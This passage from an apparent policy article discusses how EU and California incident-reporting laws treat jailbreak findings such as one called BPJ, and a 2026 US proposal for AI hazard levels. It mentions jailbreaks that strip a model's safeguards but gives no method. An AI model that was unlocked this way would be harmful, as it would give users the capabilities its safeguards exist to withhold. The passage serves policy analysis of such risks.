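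Lawmakers wrote the existing reporting laws for other kinds of events. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which it defines by consequences such as deaths or disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents". Neither law, as passed, requires a company to rate a jailbreak on a severity scale. A finding like BPJ, made in an authorised test that harmed nobody, would not obviously count as an incident under either. In Britain, the institute's access to models still depended on developers' voluntary cooperation.

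In the United States, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposed that government agencies set hazard levels for AI within six months and specify the safeguards each level would require. The proposal was based on how the government already classifies nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. The levels would apply to AI models, not jailbreaks, but they would complement jailbreak ratings. A jailbreak that fully unlocks a model is about as dangerous as the model without its safeguards, so officials who had already rated the model would know the worst case before anyone reported a jailbreak.
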